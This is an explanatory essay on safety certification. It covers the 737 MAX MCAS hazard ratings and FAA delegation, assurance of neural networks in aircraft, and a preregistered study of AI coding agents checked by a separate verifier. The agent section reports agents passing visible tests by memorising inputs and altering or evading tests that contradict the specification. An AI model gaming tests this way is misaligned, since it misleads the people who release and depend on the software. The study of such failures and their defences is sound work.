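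Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack became too high, this software moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore make it respond to a stall that was not happening.

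### The two crashes

In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Denpasar, Indonesia. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS began to lower the nose. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention the switches.

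The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

Some commentators blamed the airlines, and Lion Air did have a poor safety record, but both pilots on its flight that crashed had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. Another Lion Air crew had recovered the day before, but only with the help of a third pilot who was not busy flying. The Ethiopian crew did cut power to the stabiliser, according to that country's investigators, but then could not move it by hand. The force needed to turn the manual wheel rises with the aircraft's speed and with how far the stabiliser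 is out of position.

### How Boeing rated the hazard

Boeing rated a failure of MCAS to work when needed as minor, since pilots would lose only some help in an unusual manoeuvre. It rated activation when MCAS should not activate as hazardous in the more extreme part of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and loads in which an aircraft may fly. Indonesia's accident investigators and the US National Transportation Safety Board both recorded that Boeing gave the same malfunction the lower rating of major in ordinary flight.

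These ratings depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem within one second and begin to correct it three seconds later. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second figure. It came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The three-second reaction time goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

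Boeing had contrary evidence of its own. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and found the outcome "catastrophic". From 2015, an internal document recorded that pilots typically responded in about four seconds, the response on which Boeing based its rating, but that a pilot who took more than ten could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed.

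Srivastava's rule that a safeguard does not lower the consequence class would have prevented this mistake. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to count on the crew, so the regulator was partly responsible for the error. Boeing also gave too little weight to the other warnings that a false angle-of-attack reading sets off. These include a violent shaking of the control column, and they can distract pilots from noticing that the stabiliser is moving.

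### What the rating saved Boeing from having to show

The Indonesian investigators noted that Boeing did not have to analyze in detail how individual faults lead to a major failure condition. It would have had to do so for a hazardous or catastrophic one.

Where Boeing did rate the malfunction as hazardous, the limit was 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. But it also took credit for the small chance, which it put at one in 1,000, that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of the envelope at the time:

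10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

MCAS itself could then malfunction as often as once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that using it to meet a safety target was not standard practice.

A catastrophic rating would have lowered the limit to 10⁻⁹. More importantly, it would have triggered the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so Boeing could not have relied on one sensor, however good its record.

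Boeing had identified a catastrophic combination of sensor faults, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Because this combination already had the worst possible rating, Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore did not show that MCAS had made a false reading from one sensor much more dangerous, even when the other sensor worked perfectly.

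### A stronger system with an old assessment

Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. It had designed the system for high-speed turns, but flight tests showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. Engineers extended MCAS to cover this and, because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, raised its maximum movement per activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the original version activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, while the low-speed version could activate on the angle of attack alone.

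At 0.27 degrees per second, a movement of 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds. A pilot who responded after four seconds would face the same 1.08 degrees as before, but one who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5. MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had corrected the first movement. Boeing concluded that several activations were no worse than one because it assumed pilots would completely undo each movement before the next.

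Programme leaders, including Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX, approved the change on 30 March 2016. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure established that the engineer did not know MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. The safety assessment was based on Revision C of the requirements. Revision D added the low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The international reviewers found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed remained the critical case and that the assessment therefore did not need to change.

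The rules for modified aircraft made this easier to miss. Because the MAX was officially a version of the 737, Boeing had to show compliance only for the parts it changed and any areas those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous model and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not require Boeing to examine how the sensors affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators also examine the areas that affect a changed part.

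### Did certified software cause the crashes?

Rushby observed before the MAX that no passenger crash had been attributed to software error, but similar claims still appear. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes a statistical way to certify AI systems, states that there is no recorded commercial crash attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178.

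For MCAS itself, this is defensible if "failure" means the code departed from its detailed requirements. Investigators did not trace either crash to a programming error in MCAS. MCAS received a high angle-of-attack reading and lowered the nose, as Boeing had specified. It did violate some of Boeing's broader design requirements, which prohibited it from interfering with recovery from a dive or having "any objectionable interaction" with the pilots' flying. But those are aims for the whole system, and a programmer could not have met them while following the instruction to rely on one sensor.

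The claim is open to doubt even in its narrow sense, because another piece of MAX software did depart from its requirements. An alert that the FAA had certified as a standard feature should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and kept delivering the aircraft. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. Because the alert never appeared, the earlier crew could not report it, and mechanics could not use it to identify the bad sensor.

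The claim is also a poor measure of how safe certified software is. By Rushby's definition, a system also fails when it does the wrong thing, so MCAS failed twice, with fatal results. Levy and Perl argue that aviation proves complex systems can meet verifiable numerical limits on failure. The MAX fits this argument poorly. Whether the strictest limit applies depends on how severe a failure is judged to be, and it never applied to MCAS because that judgement was wrong.

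A catastrophic rating could have prevented the crashes mainly because the rule against single failures would have forced Boeing to change the requirements. After the crashes, Boeing did this by redesigning MCAS to compare both sensors. A higher software level alone would not have been enough, because the extra tests and reviews would have confirmed that the code read one sensor and acted on it, as the requirements specified.

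### Who did the checking

The FAA delegates much of its certification work through Organization Designation Authorization. A manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, and the FAA authorises them to review designs and approve documents on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

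At the start of the MAX project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance. The FAA delegated more as the work went on, including the safety documents related to MCAS, which it had initially kept for its own review.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing pointed out to the committee in 2020 that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system by name and described it as new. But according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, FAA engineers could not have learned from the certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. They received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The assumptions about pilots stayed in Boeing's internal papers, and Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe MCAS's extension to low speeds.

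Boeing employees planned some of the vagueness. In 2013 they worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, speed trim. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the idea. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after programme leaders approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found it hard to tell whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had merely shown poor judgement.

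Boeing also never gave the FAA the ten-second simulator result. Four of its authorised employees knew about it. No rule specifically required them to pass it on, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

### The case for delegation

Rushby acknowledges that such an arrangement can look like a fox guarding a henhouse, but argues that employees can know their own system more intimately than an outsider, and that using them puts many more people to work on oversight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review adds that most aviation authorities delegate, and that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. The general safety record supports them. In the five years before the MAX crashes, when delegation was widely used, airlines worldwide averaged about one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

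The MAX supports the argument about knowledge, because insiders found the two weaknesses that mattered most in the crashes years before they happened. In December 2015 one of Boeing's authorised employees asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a concern also arose about whether pilots could cope with repeated activations.

Boeing's authorised employees had the relevant knowledge but lacked an easy way to tell the FAA. Boeing's procedures required them to try to settle a question internally first, and to file a summary of any technical conversation they had with the regulator. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of those who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. IEEE's definition of managerial independence includes the freedom to report findings without the developers' approval,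 and Boeing's employees had little of that freedom.

The regulator's 45 people could not have checked everything that 1,500 did, but this is a weaker argument for delegation than it looks. Delegation works only if the regulator can tell which parts to check again, and two people per aircraft programme, some of them new to the job, were badly placed to do that.

The international reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, since FAA specialists who saw the whole system might have noticed that it relied on a single sensor. But the four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, and an FAA engineer who trusted it might have accepted Boeing's rating.

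Keeping a decision inside the regulator does not guarantee independence either. In 2018 Boeing stopped fitting a layer of copper foil that protected the 787's fuel tanks from lightning. FAA specialists rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers overruled the specialists a week later. Managers are entitled to overrule specialists and may sometimes be right. But in a draft survey from 2020, many of the FAA's safety staff said their senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals.

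### The 2020 reform and Boeing's authority since

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020, and several of its provisions correspond closely to what had gone wrong:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it might fail.
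- For critical design features, the FAA must review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the safety assessment.
- The FAA must approve new members of a manufacturer's certification unit, and the manufacturer may not interfere with their work.

The second provision is the most important for severity. If it had applied to MCAS, the FAA would have had to examine the assumed four-second pilot response before Boeing's employees could approve anything that depended on it. To reject that assumption, the FAA would still have had to question its own guidance.

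The Act also ordered an expert review of safety culture at manufacturers with delegated authority. The review panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its checking unit had left less room for interference. Managers could still retaliate against the unit's staff through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs, so the staff lacked full financial independence.

The FAA has adjusted how much it delegates. In November 2019 it took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, which confirm that each aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 and renewed Boeing's overall delegated authority for three years instead of the five Boeing wanted. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, and the FAA limited production in response. This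 manufacturing failure was unrelated to hazard ratings, but it delayed the return of Boeing's powers.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for another three years. That September it also began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's employees taking alternate weeks. If the FAA compares the defects each group finds, it will have direct evidence on whether delegated checks are as strict as its own. The same comparison isn't possible for design approvals, because each design normally goes through certification only once.

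## Neural networks in aircraft: applying the levels to machine learning

The requirements for MCAS were wrong, but Boeing had written them down, and anyone who read them closely could have seen that the system relied on one sensor. Aircraft makers now want to use neural networks for tasks such as reading runway signs, guiding landings and avoiding collisions. Their developers don't write down most of the detailed behaviour. A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output by multiplying and adding numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a large set of examples.

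The severity classes and software levels carry over to networks unchanged, but much of the evidence that DO-178C requires does not.

### What a trained network breaks

DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A network that detects No Entry signs has a clear overall requirement, but no particular weight implements it. There may be millions of weights, and *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that developers arrive at them by experiment, so the finished network contains no reasons for its behaviour that a reviewer could check.

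Structural coverage also stops being useful. The code that runs a network consists mostly of a few loops of multiplication and addition, and every image passes through all of them. One test can achieve full statement coverage, and even MC/DC is easy to reach because the code contains only a few simple decisions. In the spoiler program, the right test exposed a mistake in a condition, but a network's mistakes are in its weights, and running every line of code reveals little about them.

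Nobody can fully specify how a sign looks in every light and from every angle. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that engineers may not be able to fully describe such behaviour by breaking requirements into smaller ones. The training examples have to supply the missing detail, so a shortage of pictures of wet runways has much the same effect as a missing requirement. This loss of precision is worrying because Rushby attributed essentially all flight software failures to faulty requirements.

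Randomness is less of a problem than people sometimes suggest. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. It gets certain inputs wrong every time, and nobody knows in advance which ones. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its AI working group, nevertheless describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

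### The replacement process

EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering body, are jointly writing a standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Technical Work Programme* (2026) describes a machine-learning workflow within ordinary system development. EASA has set out a similar approach in a series of concept papers. It calls the new evidence "learning assurance", the counterpart of development assurance. EASA argued in a 2021 paper, quoted in Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning process.

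Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing to the finished system. EASA adds a second V for data, training and the checks on both, which makes the diagram a W.

Developers start by defining the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is allowed to operate. For a sign detector, this would include the weather, the light, the aircraft's speed and the distance to the sign. They then collect data that represent this domain. EASA expects controls on how they select and label the data, and evidence that covers normal conditions, abnormal conditions and rare edge cases.

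Next, developers train the network and verify it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, lists EASA's main demands at this stage. Developers must test the network against its requirements, show that it behaves stably across the whole domain, and put a numerical bound on how well it generalises from its training data to new inputs. EASA acknowledges that the bounds from statistical theory are usually too loose for large networks.

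Finally, developers convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, explain why this second check matters. TVM, the usual compiler for their chosen chip design, transforms a network in so many ways that engineers struggle to trace the result back to the original. The team, from Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, wrote a simpler compiler that produces a separate output to inspect at each step. The chip also stores inputs and weights as 8-bit integers, which are less precise than the numbers normally used in training. A network could therefore pass its tests on a workstation and give different answers in the aircraft. So far the team has run only a small network, in simulation.

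EASA also sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems make decisions under human oversight, and level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention. The levels do not rank severity, since bad advice from a level 1 system could still bring down an aircraft. The amount of evidence depends on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the system. EASA's starting point is that "Introduction of AI technology cannot lower safety expectations." It does allow some relief, as a software tool that an approved organisation uses may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

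None of this yet amounts to a settled route to approval, as the table shows.

| Document | Coverage | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Networks that learn from labelled examples before installation | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | AI levels 1 and 2 | Current guidance, from March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds level 3 and further AI techniques | Proposal of 3 June 2026 |
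| NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness | Proposal of 10 November 2025 |

ED-324 is already late. The working group released a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and EUROCAE was then aiming to publish at the end of that year. The group's next meeting is on 7 December 2026, which leaves little time to meet the new publication date. The first edition will not cover systems that keep learning in flight.

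EASA (2026) took comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August. NPA 2025-07 starts its formal rulemaking and responds to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA does not specify tools or processes. Developers will therefore have to work these out themselves, even when the documents are final.

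### From error rate to safety target

DO-178C assigns software a level but no failure rate. Pai expects regulators to require both a level and a failure rate for a neural network. The rate is easier to define for a network than for ordinary code. It is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs.

Pai's example is a system that detects No Entry signs and warns the crew while an aircraft taxis. The pilots are already watching for signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai divides this limit among the parts of the system, allows for two signs on an average flight, and arrives at a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the network, or one missed sign in 5,000.

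The network can be much less accurate than that on a single image. It sees 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore misses the sign only if the network fails on seven or more. If the network fails on each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

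where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways of choosing *i* images out of 12. Pai sets the requirement at *p* ≤ 0.1. The table shows the result for this and other values.

| Images on which the network fails | Chance of missing the sign | Within the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴? | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | No | D |
| 12.4% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Borderline | D |
| 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes | D |
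| 5% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes | D |

Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% makes a missed sign about 100 times rarer. The level stays at D because it depends on what happens when the warning is missing. If crews came to rely on the system and analysts reclassified a missing warning as major, the limit would become 100 times stricter, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the network, assuming its share stayed the same. The 5% network would still meet that limit, but the developers would have to satisfy level C's much longer list of objectives.

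After the 737 MAX, any rating that relies on pilots deserves suspicion. Pai assumes less of pilots than Boeing did, since they only have to keep doing what they do today, without diagnosing a malfunction in seconds. But EASA warns that people may trust AI systems too much. If crews who are used to the warning look less carefully for signs, the minor rating is wrong, however accurate the network is.

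Developers also have to measure the error rate precisely enough. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here *n* is the number of test images, ε is the largest acceptable measurement error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The network has to score 10% or lower, and the system misses its target at 12.4%. Pai allows a measurement error of half the gap between these figures, so ε is 0.012. With δ at 0.001, the test needs 26,393 images. If the developers held the network to 5% instead, the gap would be wider and 2,777 images would be enough. Higher accuracy can therefore reduce the number of images needed to demonstrate the same target.

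Both calculations assume that the images are independent, but successive frames from one camera are not. Glare that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where all 12 images succeed or fail together, a network with a 10% error rate misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges the correlation and uses the formula only to set requirements, not to verify that a network meets them. A more direct check would count whole approaches to signs. Showing with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 would take 14,978 independent approaches without a miss, according to the formula for failure-free trials.

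### Why demonstrations reach about level C

Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted machine learning into conventional development assurance up to level C in a few applications, including runway-sign classification. They consider standard verification methods insufficient for levels A and B.

Testing becomes impractical at about the same point. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major condition, takes about 300,000 hours without that failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft can fly that many hours in a year. Showing that a failure meets the limit for a hazardous condition takes 30 million hours.

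Developers of conventional software get past this obstacle with evidence that the software is correct, but the objectives that levels B and A add are a poor fit for neural networks. Stricter structural coverage reveals little about the weights. More of the reviews must also be independent, but an independent reviewer can't check a million weights against detailed requirements any better than the developer can, because nobody wrote those requirements.

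Mathematical proof might supply the missing evidence. Researchers have used the Reluplex tool to prove ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but the computing effort grows exponentially with the size of the network. Level C is therefore roughly the limit of what good data, testing and conventional reviews can support. A more accurate network would not change that, because developers would still lack a way to show that it makes no dangerous errors.

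### A collision-avoidance network with a safety net

Christensen and colleagues attempted a more dangerous task, although they did not assign their system a software level. ACAS X is a new generation of equipment that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers calculate the best advice for each situation in advance and store it in a table. Even a much reduced version of the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but recent flight management computers have only about 512 MB.

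A neural network can learn the table and take up far less space, but it gets some entries wrong, and one wrong entry might send a pilot towards the other aircraft. The team therefore added a "safety net", a second, smaller table with the correct advice for every situation the network gets wrong. The program checks this table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't listed.

The team built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

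| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the full table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct on its own | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Network and safety net together | 100% | 100% |
| Memory | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

Both answered in less than 50 microseconds on average on a workstation's processor, and ACAS X needs an answer only once a second. The team trained and tested the networks on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake because it hides poor performance on new inputs. Here the data contained every situation in the table, so there were no new inputs.

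A less accurate network would need a larger safety net, and therefore more memory, but the combined system would give the same advice. This is possible because the original table is a complete specification, which most networks lack. No table lists every possible photograph of a runway sign, so the method cannot be used for a network that recognizes those signs.

The guarantee also has limits within collision avoidance. It covers only the situations in the table, and the program rounds a real encounter to the nearest one. The turning system assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. A full version would have about 1.2 billion situations per network, over 20,000 times as many as the simplified one. The safety net reproduces any bad advice in the original table.

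### Guards, and when they fail

For tasks without a complete table, engineers can add a guard, which is a conventionally developed monitor that overrides the network when necessary. Rushby recommends the same kind of monitor for ordinary software. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a set block of airspace. A network flies the aircraft, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft crosses the boundary.

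Suppose that leaving the airspace could be catastrophic. Without a guard, a network error could cause this directly, so the network would need level A evidence. With a guard, a network error alone could at worst trigger an override and spoil the flight, which might count as minor. Leaving the airspace is still as severe a hazard as before, so the guard has to meet level A instead. This is consistent with Srivastava's rule that a safeguard does not lower the consequence class, as long as the class stays attached to the hazard and somebody proves that the guard works.

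The argument fails if the guard relies on the network for its information. A self-driving car might have a guard that blocks any move towards a pedestrian. If the guard's picture of the surroundings comes from a network that has missed the pedestrian, the guard will allow the move. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related failure in the Uber crash that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact as she walked her bicycle across the road. But the software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never predicted her path, so a guard using the same picture would have had no path to check.

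Giving the guard its own network helps less than it might seem to, because both networks can fail in the same situations. If each network missed one dangerous situation in 10,000, and the misses were independent, both would miss only one in 100 million. But if just 1% of the situations that defeat the first also defeat the second, both would miss one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to demonstrate independence, since some situations are hard for any system. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Networks that interpret images may differ, but it isn't safe to assume that better networks will fail more independently.

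A guard also needs a safe action to take. A drone can turn back at a boundary, but a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind, and braking does not prevent every kind of collision.

### How far to trust the network

Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the network as little as possible and get assurance from the guards around it. They call this the dependability perspective. The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to seek assurance from the network itself through better data, training and testing, as EASA's learning assurance largely does. They see the two as ends of a spectrum and accept that many systems will need some of both.

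Their main argument is that confidence in critical systems has always depended on a near-complete understanding of how they work, which nobody has for a large network. Understanding also lets assessors conclude more from the same amount of testing. If they are 95% confident that a conventional program has no dangerous faults, and it then runs for 10,000 hours without failing, they can expect about another 100,000 hours without a failure. That might cover the first year in service, and the experience from that year would then support the next. Without such prior confidence, assessors have only Littlewood and Strigini's even odds of another 10,000 hours without a failure. They may never have that confidence in a neural network, because it comes from a kind of review that can't be done on one.

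One objection is that a guarded network can do only what a simpler program can check. Developers want networks mainly for jobs that conventional software does badly, such as recognising objects. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that guards without AI are crude and that people may not accept their interventions. They also suggest changing the job so that a simple guard is enough, for example by running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track instead of a shared road. That would make the bus safer but would also remove much of the reason for using AI. EASA notes that some AI applications reduce risks that conventional methods cannot, so too much caution can also lead to deaths.

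How much the approach gives up depends on the task. The drone loses little, because its guard acts only at the boundary. A sign detector that only warns the crew can be useful without a guard, provided the pilots keep looking. The loss is greatest when a network takes over the lookout entirely, because any guard good enough to replace the network would probably need a network too.

For such cases Bloomfield and Rushby propose layers, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the reactor, a second keeps it within safe limits and a third shuts it down. In a car, one AI system would drive, a different one would watch for danger, and a simple, fully assured emergency system would act last. The second system would make abrupt braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. But the assured system would have to recognise every danger that the other two missed, and nobody has yet built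 a system that can do this.

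## Software written by AI agents: self-testing against a separate verifier

A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs with little supervision, can turn a specification into conventional source code. Reviewers can trace that code to its requirements and measure how well tests cover it, as DO-178C requires. But the same agent often also writes the tests, decides which outputs are correct, and reports that the work is ready. It produces code faster than people can read it, so whoever releases the software increasingly depends on test results supplied by the agent.

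### Three ways an agent's own tests can mislead

One program that Sion and April studied is a small online service that takes payments. If a customer's connection drops and the app sends the payment request again, the service must not charge the customer twice. The app therefore attaches the same key to both requests, and the service treats a request as a repeat if it has already seen that key from that customer.

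An agent building this service may work towards the tests instead of the specification. It revises the program until the tests pass, and many wrong programs can pass a small set of tests. In the worst case it recognises the two payments in the test and returns the expected answers for those alone. Sion and April measure the problem as an evaluation gap:

gap = P(program passes the visible tests) − P(program passes the hidden tests)

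The visible and hidden tests come from the same specification, but the agent never sees the hidden ones. Sion and April cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that on larger tasks agents passed nearly all the visible tests but still failed hidden ones, sometimes because they had memorised the test inputs. Zhong and colleagues found that agents often altered or evaded tests that contradicted the specification.

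An agent can also misread a requirement and repeat the mistake in both the code and the tests. Suppose it thinks a key counts only within one login session. It will write a service that charges again when the customer logs back in and retries, and a test that expects the second charge, so the test will pass even though the charge is wrong.

Even an agent that understands the rule and programs it correctly may never test a retry from a new session. The service works today, but if a later change breaks this behaviour, every test will still pass.

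### A preregistered comparison

In October 2026 Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier does better. They wrote the payments service themselves, and had two other AI models, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, write a room-booking service and an equipment-loan service. Each service had ten requirements, a correct reference program, a few visible tests and a larger hidden set. Across the three services there were 46 deliberate faults, each one small edit to the reference program that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

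The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to make the program pass both sets of tests. A verifier then started in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. In one condition, it wrote tests from the specification alone. In another, it could also read the program, and it received up to six "mutants", copies of the program with small errors that its tests had missed. The fullest check used both methods, starting with the specification alone. When a verifier's test failed, the builder learned which input had caused the failure and which requirement was involved, but it never saw the test itself, so it could not tailor the program to it.

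Sion and April fixed the models, hypotheses and main analysis in advance and ran every condition five times on each service. The table shows the share of deliberate faults that each set of tests detected.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments (14 faults) | Room booking (17 faults) | Equipment loans (15 faults) | Average of the services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
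| Same model, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, specification and program together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, specification first, then program | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Another provider's model, specification first, then program | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The fullest check by the same model had a higher detection rate than the builder's tests on 11 faults and a lower one on a single fault. They tied on the other 34. If neither were really better, each of the 12 untied faults would be a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be

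2 × (1 + 12) / 2¹² ≈ 0.006

The figure is still 0.006 after the Holm correction, which allows for the fact that Sion and April tested two hypotheses.

The verifier's extra detections came from subtle behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. In every run, the builder tied payment keys, and the bookmarks that mark a place in a long list of results, to the customer. Two of the deliberate faults tied these to the login session instead. The builder's tests caught neither fault in ten chances, while the verifier caught them in six. On equipment loans, the builder's tests and all the same-model verifiers found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, so the separate verifier added nothing.

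A verifier that started from the specification also found problems in the specification. Sion and April had left five points open in the documents and payments service, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The same-model verifier flagged the empty-key question in all five runs of the fullest check, while the builder never did. Rushby traces many flight software failures to faulty requirements, so these questions may be more useful than the additional faults the verifier found.

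### What the study could not measure

GPT-5.5, the verifier from another provider, did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. This does not show that using a different provider adds nothing, because Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task.

A more basic difficulty is that the builder's final program passed every visible and hidden test in all 15 runs. A different model is useful mainly because it might not share the builder's misreadings, and here there were none to catch. The study therefore provides good evidence about gaps in an agent's tests but almost none about the other two ways those tests can mislead.

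For the same reason, nobody knows how often the verifier would have stopped a faulty release. Under Sion and April's rule, a single failed test blocked a program, and the fullest check blocked 14 of 15 correct programs. Much of this happened because their harness, the program that runs the tests, could not run tests written in one common format and recorded them as failures. These made up 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. They had already left invalid tests out of the detection scores. When they ran the affected tests properly, the verifier's lead over the builder became 11 faults to none.

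With the harness corrected, the fullest check still blocked eight of the 15 programs, although only 0.7% of its tests were wrong. One wrong test is enough to block a release, and at that rate a set of 100 tests has about an even chance of containing one. For instance, some of the wrong tests required the service to accept passwords made of characters that a computer cannot encode, which the specification did not address. A team that gets false alarms on half of its good releases will soon ignore the check, so someone has to review the disputed tests as well as the verdict. In one run, the builder identified the harness defect while explaining why it was rejecting the verifier's complaints.

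### Separate authors, shared mistakes

IEEE 1012 describes how to separate a verifier from a developer, but the two may still miss the same errors. The classic evidence on this comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

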